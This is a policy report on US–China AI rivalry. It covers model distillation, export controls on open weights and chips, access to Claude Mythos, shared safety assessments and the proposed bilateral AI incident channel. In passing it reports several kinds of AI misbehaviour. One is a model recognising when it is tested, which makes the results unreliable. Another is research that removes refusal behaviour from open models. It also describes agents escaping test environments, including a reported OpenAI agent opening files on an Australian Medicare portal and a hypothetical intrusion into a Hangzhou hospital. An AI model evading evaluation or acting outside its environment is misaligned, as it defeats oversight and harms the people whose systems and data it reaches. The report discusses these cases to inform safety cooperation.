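China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao. The charge of double standards has some merit, because American developers trained their models on books and websites, often without the owners' consent. Chinese experts quoted in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) attributed the complaints to American fear of losing a technological monopoly. Neither response addresses the specific claim about fraudulent accounts.

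Distillation is also a safety issue because a copied model may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. American companies have responded by revealing less. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that in October Anthropic introduced a function that stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Such measures may protect the company, but they could also make it harder for honest outside researchers to study how its models behave.

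### Signs that each side may restrict open models

In July 2026 American officials considered banning or limiting foreign open models. A group of 179 start-ups objected that this would be a "tax on intelligence", since they relied on cheaper foreign models. David Sacks, who still advises Trump informally, wrote that the panic over the Chinese model Kimi needed to stop. By mid-October the government had not used distillation as grounds to put any Chinese model developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Zhou describes narrower steps instead, such as bans on government purchases of Chinese models.

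China acted next. The export controls that the commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October would also require licences for the core technology of large models, including their weights. A model would fall under the proposal if it met any of these conditions, according to ChinaTalk:

- **Training:** at least 10^26 computing operations. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this.
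- **Size:** at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had, among them Kimi K3.
- **Rank:** among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or amount of use.

The training threshold matches the one in Biden's reporting rule and California's SB 53, but the Chinese ministries would use it to decide which technology needs export permission.

The commerce ministry justified the proposal as a safeguard against misuse, but the details suggest that protecting know-how matters at least as much. A model could need a licence because it is popular, though popularity is a poor measure of danger. The proposal exempts weights already in the public domain, so criminals could still download the most capable Chinese models that are openly available today. The Straits Times also reports that open-source exports could get automatic licences.

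The ministries did not plan to control foreigners' online use of Chinese models, such as through websites and apps. That makes sense for safety, because the company providing a model can still block users, and commercially, because it keeps its technology and earns money from customers.

Exporters had to register from the day of the announcement. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account linked to state television. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is letting the flow of open models continue while making clear that it can stop it. The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*,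 2026).

The proposal also undercuts some of China's promises to poorer countries. A government that builds its health service on a Chinese model would depend on a licensing office in Beijing for the next version.

### Chip controls and the rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls are meant to keep China behind and limit its military's use of AI. Supporters also see them as a safety measure, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a country with fewer chips will reach dangerous abilities later. The Trump administration has since allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced processor. According to Udinmwen, Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was developing its own chips.

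Chinese companies got around the limits by smuggling chips and by renting time on chips in foreign data centres, which American law had not clearly forbidden. The Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting abroad and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

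On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule against this renting, which works as follows:

1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power.
2. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
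3. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must find out who a centre's customers are, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign.
4. Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for some American companies.

The limit is low for frontier work. Even running nonstop at full speed, 750 such chips would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. They would take about ten months to complete a training run as large as China's biggest so far. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips to run existing models or train smaller ones.

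Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the US rule also covers computing power used to train models for Chinese companies, so they cannot avoid it by having a foreign partner train a model on their behalf.

Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to people in another, and the rule does this, since a Malaysian data centre would need American permission to choose its customers. But Beijing does something similar. It reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and its October draft would let it block such deals through export licences.

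The rule also brings developing countries into the dispute. The US government singled out the five countries because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up in China. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are also founding members of WAICO, and Chinese diplomats can now tell them that the United States puts competition with China ahead of their access to AI.

Chip controls may also encourage distillation, which American officials complain about. Asia Times (2026) describes how Chinese firms turned to distillation and more efficient designs as chips became harder to get. If the new rule works, the shortage will get worse and distillation will become more attractive. The controls can delay Chinese models, but the delay protects people only if someone uses the time to improve safeguards.

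### Access to Claude Mythos

Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos with selected defenders, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July 2026, but it still included no Chinese organisations. The exclusion is defensible, because Anthropic could not know whether a Chinese bank would pass what it learned to the state's hackers.

The exclusion also harms defenders elsewhere, because criminals who break into an unpatched Chinese network can use it to attack others. Chinese users do get patches for widely used software when the maker publishes them, but nobody outside China will find the flaws in software that only Chinese companies use.

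The US government then went further than Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after Fable's public release, it ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic withdrew Fable for all users. MacCarthy and Schonander reported in July that Washington had lifted the order for Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. The order covered allies as well as rivals, so British and European institutions learned that Washington could cut off an American model at short notice.

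This strengthens the Chinese argument for models that users can download and keep. The counter-argument is that if a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, there is time to respond only if it can be withdrawn.

### Whether safety talks can stay separate

MacCarthy and Schonander want the US–China dialogue to exclude chips, open models and access to American models, and they don't want either side to trade concessions in it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter chip controls, agrees that the talks should cover only safety. But he also wants safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development somewhat, with modest constraints on the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this as a form of arms control.

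Officials have kept AI talks separate from chip disputes before. The Geneva talks of May 2024 took place on the day Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods, including semiconductors. In 2026 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after Washington released the chip rule, on the day it took effect. China's account of the meeting still promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

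Some evidence also suggests that the AI talks are only weakly separated from disputes over trade and chips. In September Xinhua described the two sides' discussions of AI as part of their trade consultations. Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks and also pushed through the chip rule, according to Politico, as cited by Global Times. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule violated understandings between the two leaders. Beijing has previously used talks on shared dangers as leverage. It suspended climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and arms control talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to the island.

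As a modest precaution, Xiao proposes avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Washington did the opposite in November, when the two governments were still expected to hold the first session of the new dialogue. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, had predicted that the talks would yield only a few "toothless" clauses on risk, because the United States would never compromise on access to technology.

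How well safety can be separated from these disputes depends on the subject. Warning that agents have escaped from a test, or discussing how to measure biological uplift, does not affect anyone's supply of chips. A limit on releasing dangerous weights does affect the disputes, because it would constrain China's open developers while American chip controls stayed in place. Chinese officials would then be accepting two restraints while their rivals accepted one. They might still agree if they came to fear the models more than the disadvantage, and the October draft shows that they are willing to restrict Chinese companies for their own reasons.

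The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. If it lapses, Beijing will have to decide whether to keep the AI dialogue going while it retaliates over chips.

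## Shared scientific assessments and research

Even if the US–China dialogue survives the trade dispute, it will achieve little unless the two sides measure danger in the same way. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later accused Moscow of breaking the limit, partly because their estimates, made from distant seismic signals, allowed too little for the different rock under the Soviet site. In 1988 each government let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty took effect two years later. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this joint experiment as a precedent for work on AI.

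There is no standard unit for how dangerous an AI model is, as the kiloton is for the yield of a nuclear weapon. Before two governments can ban models that substantially help a beginner make a pathogen, they need to roughly agree on how much today's models help and how certain those estimates are. Since 2023, scientists have tried to give governments a shared assessment of both.

### The International AI Safety Report

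The governments at the Bletchley summit asked for the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, and each could nominate someone to its advisory panel. China chose Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University were senior advisers on that edition and the next, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing was one of the writers of both.

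The panel's members give technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. The UK government explains that, under the report's agreed procedures, the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. They make no policy recommendations, so they could report that several companies had been unable to rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons, but could not advise governments to block such models.

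These limits made it easy for Beijing to take part, because having a nominee on the list does not commit China to anything. They also make the findings easier to ignore. By contrast, governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which is slow and tends to soften the wording but makes the result hard for them to disown.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. It lists 29 countries that nominated panel members, including China. That is one fewer than in 2025, because the United States is no longer listed. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* (2025) still named Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the American member. Bengio said that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the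 final text. The US government gave no public reason, though it also voted against the members of the UN's scientific panel that February.

Chinese commentators were quick to discuss the International AI Safety Report. In a China Daily article on a Washington seminar about it, Xu (2026) named China among the countries that had nominated or supported its experts. Liu and Yuan (2026), at Fudan University, discussed its findings within weeks in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*. Xiao proposes organising the US–China dialogue around the report's three risk categories of misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks.

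The 2026 edition is also narrower, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage and keeping only risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. It warns, as the UN panel later did, that proof may come too late, but adds that governments acting too early may adopt useless measures. American and Chinese officials could both accept this and still disagree about when to act.

The report remains largely a Western product. Its secretariat is based at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. The 18 companies that reviewed the second edition include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no Chinese developer. China nevertheless backed the report, while the US government would not.

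### An assessment led from Beijing

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) was written by a group from Chinese institutions and the conference's own staff. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax contributed, as did Western academics, the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French nonprofit, but no leading American developer did. The World Internet Conference (2026) plans a new edition every year.

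One study assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier risk, using six broad measures and 22 detailed ones. Most countries had created institutions, but fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study also found that tests in different places produce evidence that is hard to compare.

The two assessments largely agree on the main risks. Both say that criminals already do harm with AI, and both treat loss of control as potentially very serious but poorly understood. This agreement is less independent than it looks, because some of the same people worked on both. Zeng, who led the Chinese project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had advised Bengio on the 2025 edition, and Ó hÉigeartaigh informally reviewed the 2026 edition. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter for Bengio and contributed to the Chinese report.

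### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has concentrated on what scientists should study next. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorted the open problems into three groups:

- **Risk assessment:** finding out how likely a system is to do harm, and how serious the harm would be.
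- **Development:** specifying what a system should do, building it that way and checking the result.
- **Control:** monitoring a system after release and stepping in when something goes wrong.

For a model that answers biology questions, assessment would include measuring how much it helps a beginner, development might include leaving pathogen data out of its training data, and control would include detecting suspicious users.

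Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua planned the meeting with Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. Scientists also came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. All of them spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

A second meeting followed in May 2026, with people from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, 2026) added a fourth group of problems, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This group covers work such as repairing software faster and screening DNA orders.

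Contributors this time included staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, and two people from the state-linked CAICT. No contributor is listed as affiliated with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or any US federal agency.

Casper and colleagues call the misuse of open-weight models a shared international concern and want developers to test what such a model could do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm. One contributor works at Alibaba, which matters because the company publishes open models itself. But the text records broad agreement among participants, and a contributor may not support every sentence.

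Both editions suggest that competitors work together on "areas of mutual interest". The 2025 edition defines these as results that developers would gain from sharing widely, while the 2026 edition requires only that sharing carry little risk. Both give a carefully defined risk threshold as their first example. They compare this cooperation to that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because a crash of either company's aircraft frightens passengers away from both.

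The comparison works better for companies than for governments. Boeing and Airbus are based in allied countries, and neither expects the other's government to turn a safety finding into a weapon, but American and Chinese officials have to consider that possibility.

### Which research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues see four ways in which joint safety research could go wrong. It might make all AI more capable, including in dangerous ways. It might help a rival catch up, or reveal secrets about other technologies, such as the weak points of a power grid. A partner might also use it to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

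The first danger is real because some safety methods also improve products. For example, developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the chatbots both less harmful and more useful.

| Area of joint work | Could it make models more capable? | Could it reveal secrets? | Could a partner sabotage it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | Seldom | Yes, if inspectors see chips or security systems | Yes, with a hidden flaw that fakes compliance |
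| Common protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident | Hardly | Hardly, if they stay general | Hardly, though states may bend standards to suit their own firms |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and testing software | Possibly | Sometimes | Yes, through tampering or misuse |
| Evaluations | Yes, through methods that bring out a model's full ability | Yes, on hacking and weapons | Little with shared question sets, more with joint testing |

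They judge verification tools and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, but do not advise against work on the other two.

#### Evaluation methods

To learn the worst a model could do, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and the techniques they use can also help a rival build a stronger model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. A hard test of hacking ability also gives developers a score to aim for, and its questions may reveal what defenders know.

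Rivals can reduce these dangers by sharing their test methods while keeping the questions private. Casper and colleagues want every evaluation report to record the model version, the tools the model had, how testers drew out its abilities and what counted as success. Laboratories in Shanghai and London could then tell why their scores differ without exchanging questions about pathogens.

Testers in both countries also face models that recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of its real behaviour. Researchers at Fudan had described a similar effect in 2025. Better test design would help both sides and reveal little about weapons.

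#### Verification tools

An evaluator looks for new information about a model, while a verifier checks a claim that someone has already made. If China declares that a company trained a model with fewer than 10^26 operations, a tool could confirm the number without showing what the model learned or how. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified cameras of an agreed resolution.

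Inspectors inside a data centre could still learn which chips it uses and how its owner guards them. A partner who helped design the tool might also leave a flaw in it to exploit later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

The larger difficulty is that the tools are not ready. Methods for mathematically proving that software behaves as specified don't yet work for large language models. Devices that count computing operations are at an early stage and would have to resist tampering. Some of the research that is safest to share is therefore years away from supporting an agreement.

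#### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings, looking for patterns in its calculations that correspond to, for example, an intention to deceive. Bucknall and colleagues do not assess this field, but the four dangers they describe also apply to it.

Much of the basic work carries little risk of exposing secrets, because anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen models or Meta's Llama and study the same calculations. Sabotage is also unlikely when each team can repeat the other's experiment. A greater worry is that the findings could help people disable safeguards. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues traced refusals in a range of open models largely to a single pattern in the models' calculations, and removing it stopped the refusals. Knowing how a model solves problems could also help a developer build a cheaper one.

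Outsiders would need the weights of the strongest closed models to study them, and those weights are the developers' most valuable secret. The practical course is to publish methods tested on open models and let each company apply them to its own models. The dispute over distillation complicates a related technique, which is reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Casper and colleagues want this reasoning to stay honest and readable, but American companies are hiding more of it from customers.

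### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes first appeared in February 2025, alongside the Paris summit. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Network" is more accurate than "association", because the body links existing institutes.

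DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists research, testing, standards and international cooperation among the institute's tasks. At the launch, the institute's website named ten experts without giving their roles, and nobody had announced a director. Its members did not include Zeng's Beijing institute, although Zeng was China's nominee to Bengio's panel. A foreign scientist could therefore have taken either institute to be China's representative on AI safety.

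Some observers had expected more after the Communist Party called for oversight systems in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published after the 2025 Shanghai conference, describes the association as a platform for talking to foreigners that is not yet equipped to do significant research or testing of its own. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the association's creation a pivotal moment but expect domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension to hold it back.

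The association's contacts with the West consist mostly of meetings. According to Tsinghua University, more than 70 people attended a workshop during the Shanghai conference, including delegates from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea. Neither the association nor any Western institute has published a joint test of a model.

Singapore may be the best route to a shared assessment. Its AI safety institute belongs to the international testing network, which China has not joined, and Chinese laboratories attend its conferences. Singaporean testers could compare Chinese and British methods without an agreement between China and Britain.

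### What keeps researchers apart

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans. But the complete figures stop at 2022, before much of the recent tension.

Xiao writes that direct contact has since become increasingly limited. She describes researchers who fear that a frank technical discussion could cause political or regulatory trouble for them or their employers, or make later travel harder.

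Both the US and Chinese governments have given researchers reasons to be wary of working together. In 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion, a policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. In May 2025 the State Department said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students in critical fields, though Trump later said they were welcome. Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers in early 2025 to avoid travelling to the United States. China also widened its legal definition of espionage in 2023 to cover more kinds of documents and data.

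In 2021 American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over his ties to China. They dropped the case a year later, but it had already done harm, because other scientists had seen that foreign collaboration could lead to prosecution.

The case for these limits is that nobody can take back knowledge once it is shared. A method for testing whether an AI can break into networks is also useful to a military hacker, and an American professor may not know whom else a Chinese colleague works for. Openness has helped a rival before, through the research laboratory that Microsoft set up in Beijing in 1998. The laboratory trained people who went on to build China's AI industry, and in 2015 a team there made an advance in training deep neural networks that developers everywhere adopted.

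American and European universities ask academics to check a partner's military links, sanctions lists and export controls, but Bucknall and colleagues find that few of these checks consider the particular technology involved. A professor who wants to agree on a definition of an AI incident may therefore face the same questions as one who shares ways to bring out a model's hacking ability, and may decide that neither project is worth the trouble. Sorting projects by the four dangers would let officials concentrate on projects like the second.

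Unequal access to models is harder to fix. The security argument for withholding Claude Mythos from Chinese banks also applies to Chinese testers, and MacCarthy and Schonander think the subject is too sensitive in Washington for the official talks. But without access, Chinese scientists have to trust the companies that sell the strongest models for much of the evidence about them.

Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure testing systems that keep the test questions private. If such a system also hid the model, a Chinese team could test an American model without direct access to it, and the developer would never see the questions. Both sides would still have to trust whoever ran the system. Xiao's proposal to hold meetings in third countries would also suit this arrangement.

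## Joint measures open to the United States and China

Scientists from both countries can compare methods at conferences, but a promise to warn each other about a dangerous model has to come from the governments. American and Chinese officials have held formal talks on AI since May 2024. The most practical result is the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026, but neither government has publicly explained how it will work.

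### Official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024 ended without a joint statement or a date for a second meeting. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, and Yang Tao, the diplomat in charge of China's relations with North America, led the Chinese team. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American chip restrictions. In August Beijing said that a second round would follow at a suitable time, but none had taken place when Biden left office.

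In Geneva, the American specialists wanted to compare technical risks and had no authority over export controls, the policy Yang's ministry most wanted to change. Neither side left with work to finish before the next meeting, so neither lost much by putting that meeting off.

Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. They also agreed there to create a Board of Trade, which began work in late September, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The officials handling trade soon took up AI as well. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a channel for AI concerns when they met in New York on 20 September to prepare the next summit, as eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported.

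Four days later China's commerce ministry called this exchange the two countries' first dialogue on AI, which leaves out the Geneva talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), it was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts and plans for a trade council and an investment council. Bessent and He can commit their governments much further than the Geneva diplomats could. But they also bargain over tariffs, so either may be tempted to hold back on AI to gain something elsewhere.

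The Washington summit followed within days. Besides the dialogue and the incident channel, the leaders agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also said they would both call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November.

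In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the dialogue integral to a constructive relationship of "strategic stability" with the United States. This gives the dialogue political weight, but also makes it an obvious thing to suspend if the relationship worsens.

On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, in which he expected the two sides to exchange test methods. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, but the public accounts of their meeting added no detail about the dialogue. After returning, Bessent spoke mainly about human involvement in military decisions.

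### The missing November round

The only published date for the next round is 27 November, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. The report said that preparations were under way within the trade consultations and that the two teams had met online and in person to settle the agenda and participants. On 24 November, a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as due that month. No public account of a meeting on the 27th had appeared by early December.

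The lack of an announcement probably means that the round was delayed. The Board of Trade's agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the talks the next day. Having publicised those talks so quickly, the ministry had little reason to hide a meeting that both presidents had promised. Officials may still have met privately, perhaps to avoid questions about the chip rule that Washington had just issued.

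The next opportunity is the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to meet on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investment website, cites a South China Morning Post report that lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the topics.

The mood before Miami was poor. The US government had warned American companies that China could seize their assets under new regulations if they complied with American sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. It had also announced export controls on certain robots, effective 29 December, and Reuters expected restrictions on some AI products to follow.

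### What experts want from the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese specialists to exchange technical methods without bargaining, for example by explaining how they test whether a model's safeguards work. These meetings could start at once and would continue despite considerable mistrust. But exchanging methods cannot make anyone withhold a dangerous model.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favours parallel action, in which each government tightens the rules on its own companies for its own reasons. If both required companies to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, people in both countries would be safer, even without a treaty. This is difficult at present because the US federal government has only voluntary measures to match any Chinese rule. Either government could also relax its rules without telling the other.

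Abiri similarly argues in Caixin that the two governments, having agreed to talk about risks, should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is a good subject for an exchange because Beijing registers models, Washington has asked companies to hire auditors, and each could learn from the other's results. Trump would probably refuse to make such requirements a joint obligation.

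Paul Triolo, the consultant who thinks compulsory domestic reporting must come first, wants a crisis mechanism with red lines, so that leaders know in advance which events justify an urgent call. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, goes further and wants limits on both countries, with the heavier burden on China. He has a point that warnings alone don't prevent accidents, but Beijing is unlikely to sign an agreement that its rivals say would constrain China more.

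Liu Chong, the scholar who prefers adjustable response levels to fixed red lines, would start with a minimum shared vocabulary. Some Chinese commentators close to the state seem to agree. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests an agenda for the November dialogue. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one.

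A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that the two sides had left the specific questions for November because time was very short in September. Sun Bingyan of China's University of International Relations says in Phoenix's *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026) that the framework still has to separate safety risks from questions of how to regulate research, and he wants it to settle which incidents require prompt contact.

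Xiao Qian of Tsinghua would start with misuse by non-state actors, where agreement is easiest. However, the incidents that made the channel urgent in 2026 were mostly malfunctions, so officials may not be able to start there.

These proposals conflict mainly over the final goal of the talks. All of them could start with Liu's vocabulary, because specialists cannot compare tests, and leaders cannot use a hotline sensibly, unless they roughly agree on what an incident is.

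### How a warning would travel

Suppose an American company's agent leaves its test environment and opens patient records at a hospital in Hangzhou. An incident channel would work as follows:

1. Somebody detects the intrusion. The hospital may notice a strange login, or the company may notice that its agent is contacting an outside computer.
2. The company reports to American officials, and the hospital reports to Chinese ones.
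3. Officials decide whether the event passes the threshold for a foreign notice. One possible test is whether an AI system acted on computers in the other country without its operator's permission, and either reached a sensitive system or is still running.
4. A duty officer in Washington sends a notice to a named counterpart in Beijing. The counterpart has to be awake, since Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead.
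5. The notice gives the time, the computers affected, what the agent did, whether it is still active and what the company has done to stop it. It leaves out the model's weights and any software flaw that attackers could still use.
6. The Chinese officer confirms receipt, checks the details with the hospital and replies with questions or evidence.

Governments have built something like this before. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish technicians had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which China and the United States have both joined. It lists what a notice should contain, including the time and place, the assumed cause and the protective measures, all of which a government can report without admitting fault.

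The comparison is imperfect because monitoring stations can measure radiation that crosses a border even if the government responsible does not admit the release, whereas an AI agent may leave no sign that its target recognises.

Public statements about the US–China channel do not explain who would staff it or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

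If the line connected the offices of Bessent and He Lifeng, every message would reach people who are also negotiating tariffs, and an engineer's tentative warning could turn into a diplomatic event. The natural alternative is to connect two technical teams that work around the clock, such as China's computer emergency response team and its American counterpart. They could handle most cases and call in political leaders only when an event looked like an attack. The two governments could test this arrangement with regular drills.

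The threshold for reports also needs to be set carefully. Automated programs constantly probe computers in both countries, and readers would soon ignore a channel that carried every probe. But a threshold that required deaths or huge losses would have excluded every known escape of 2026.

### Reporting duties at home

No government can warn another about something that its own companies have not told it. The rules that would supply the information vary widely.

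| Rule | What a company or operator must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China's emergency guidelines for generative AI (guidance) | Ten types of incident, graded at four levels of severity | The binding deadlines come from the general cybersecurity rules below |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, since November 2025 (binding) | Network incidents at the second-lowest of four levels or above | One hour for operators of critical infrastructure, four hours for most others |
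| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, under binding duties) | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 (binding) | Critical safety incidents, as the law defines them | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
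| New York's law, from January 2027 (binding) | Safety incidents, with a definition largely modelled on California's | 72 hours |

China's deadlines are by far the shortest, but they apply mainly to whoever runs the affected network. The hospital in Hangzhou would have to report within hours. It is less clear whether a Chinese laboratory would have to report if its own agent escaped and damaged a network abroad. The AI guidelines cover more of the incidents an AI developer might see, but they are only recommendations. Beijing could close the gap by giving the ten types of incident the same binding deadlines as ordinary cybersecurity incidents.

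A report due within an hour also contains very little. The Europeans allow more time, then require updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, followed by a final report. A government warning another would do best to send a short message within hours and a fuller one after the engineers have read the logs.

The weakest point is that Bessent has offered Beijing a service that depends on information the US government has no general right to receive. Companies that signed the White House accord did not promise to tell the federal government about an escape. California's companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the report to federal officials but does not have to.

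California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China could be slow and that his state could go first. California has most of the leading American developers and a working reporting law, so its officials could usefully compare reporting forms with Chinese regulators. But a state cannot conduct foreign policy, and American intelligence agencies would almost certainly not let it send Beijing details of a serious breach.

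### The agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Trump and Xi did not agree on the incident channel until late September. By mid-November OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had hacked into an Australian government data portal, The Straits Times reported.

The channel would not have helped Australia, because it connects only Washington and Beijing, but the case can show how long a warning might take. If the files had belonged to China's national health insurance, the channel had been open, and every Western rule had applied, the timing of a warning would still have depended heavily on when the company looked, because the deadlines run from the day it learns of the incident.

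| Rule | Latest report if the company notices the same day | Latest report if it finds the incident in old logs 30 days later |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Day 3 | Day 33 |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | Day 5 | Day 35 |
| California, no imminent danger | Day 15 | Day 45 |

An agent can open and copy a file in seconds, so none of these reports would have prevented the intrusion. The warning would still have helped Chinese investigators identify the cause. They might have found the intrusion on the first or second day and traced it to servers rented by an American company, but until Washington wrote to them, they would have had to guess whether a runaway program or the NSA was responsible. A message on the fifth day would come after the period when that uncertainty was most dangerous.

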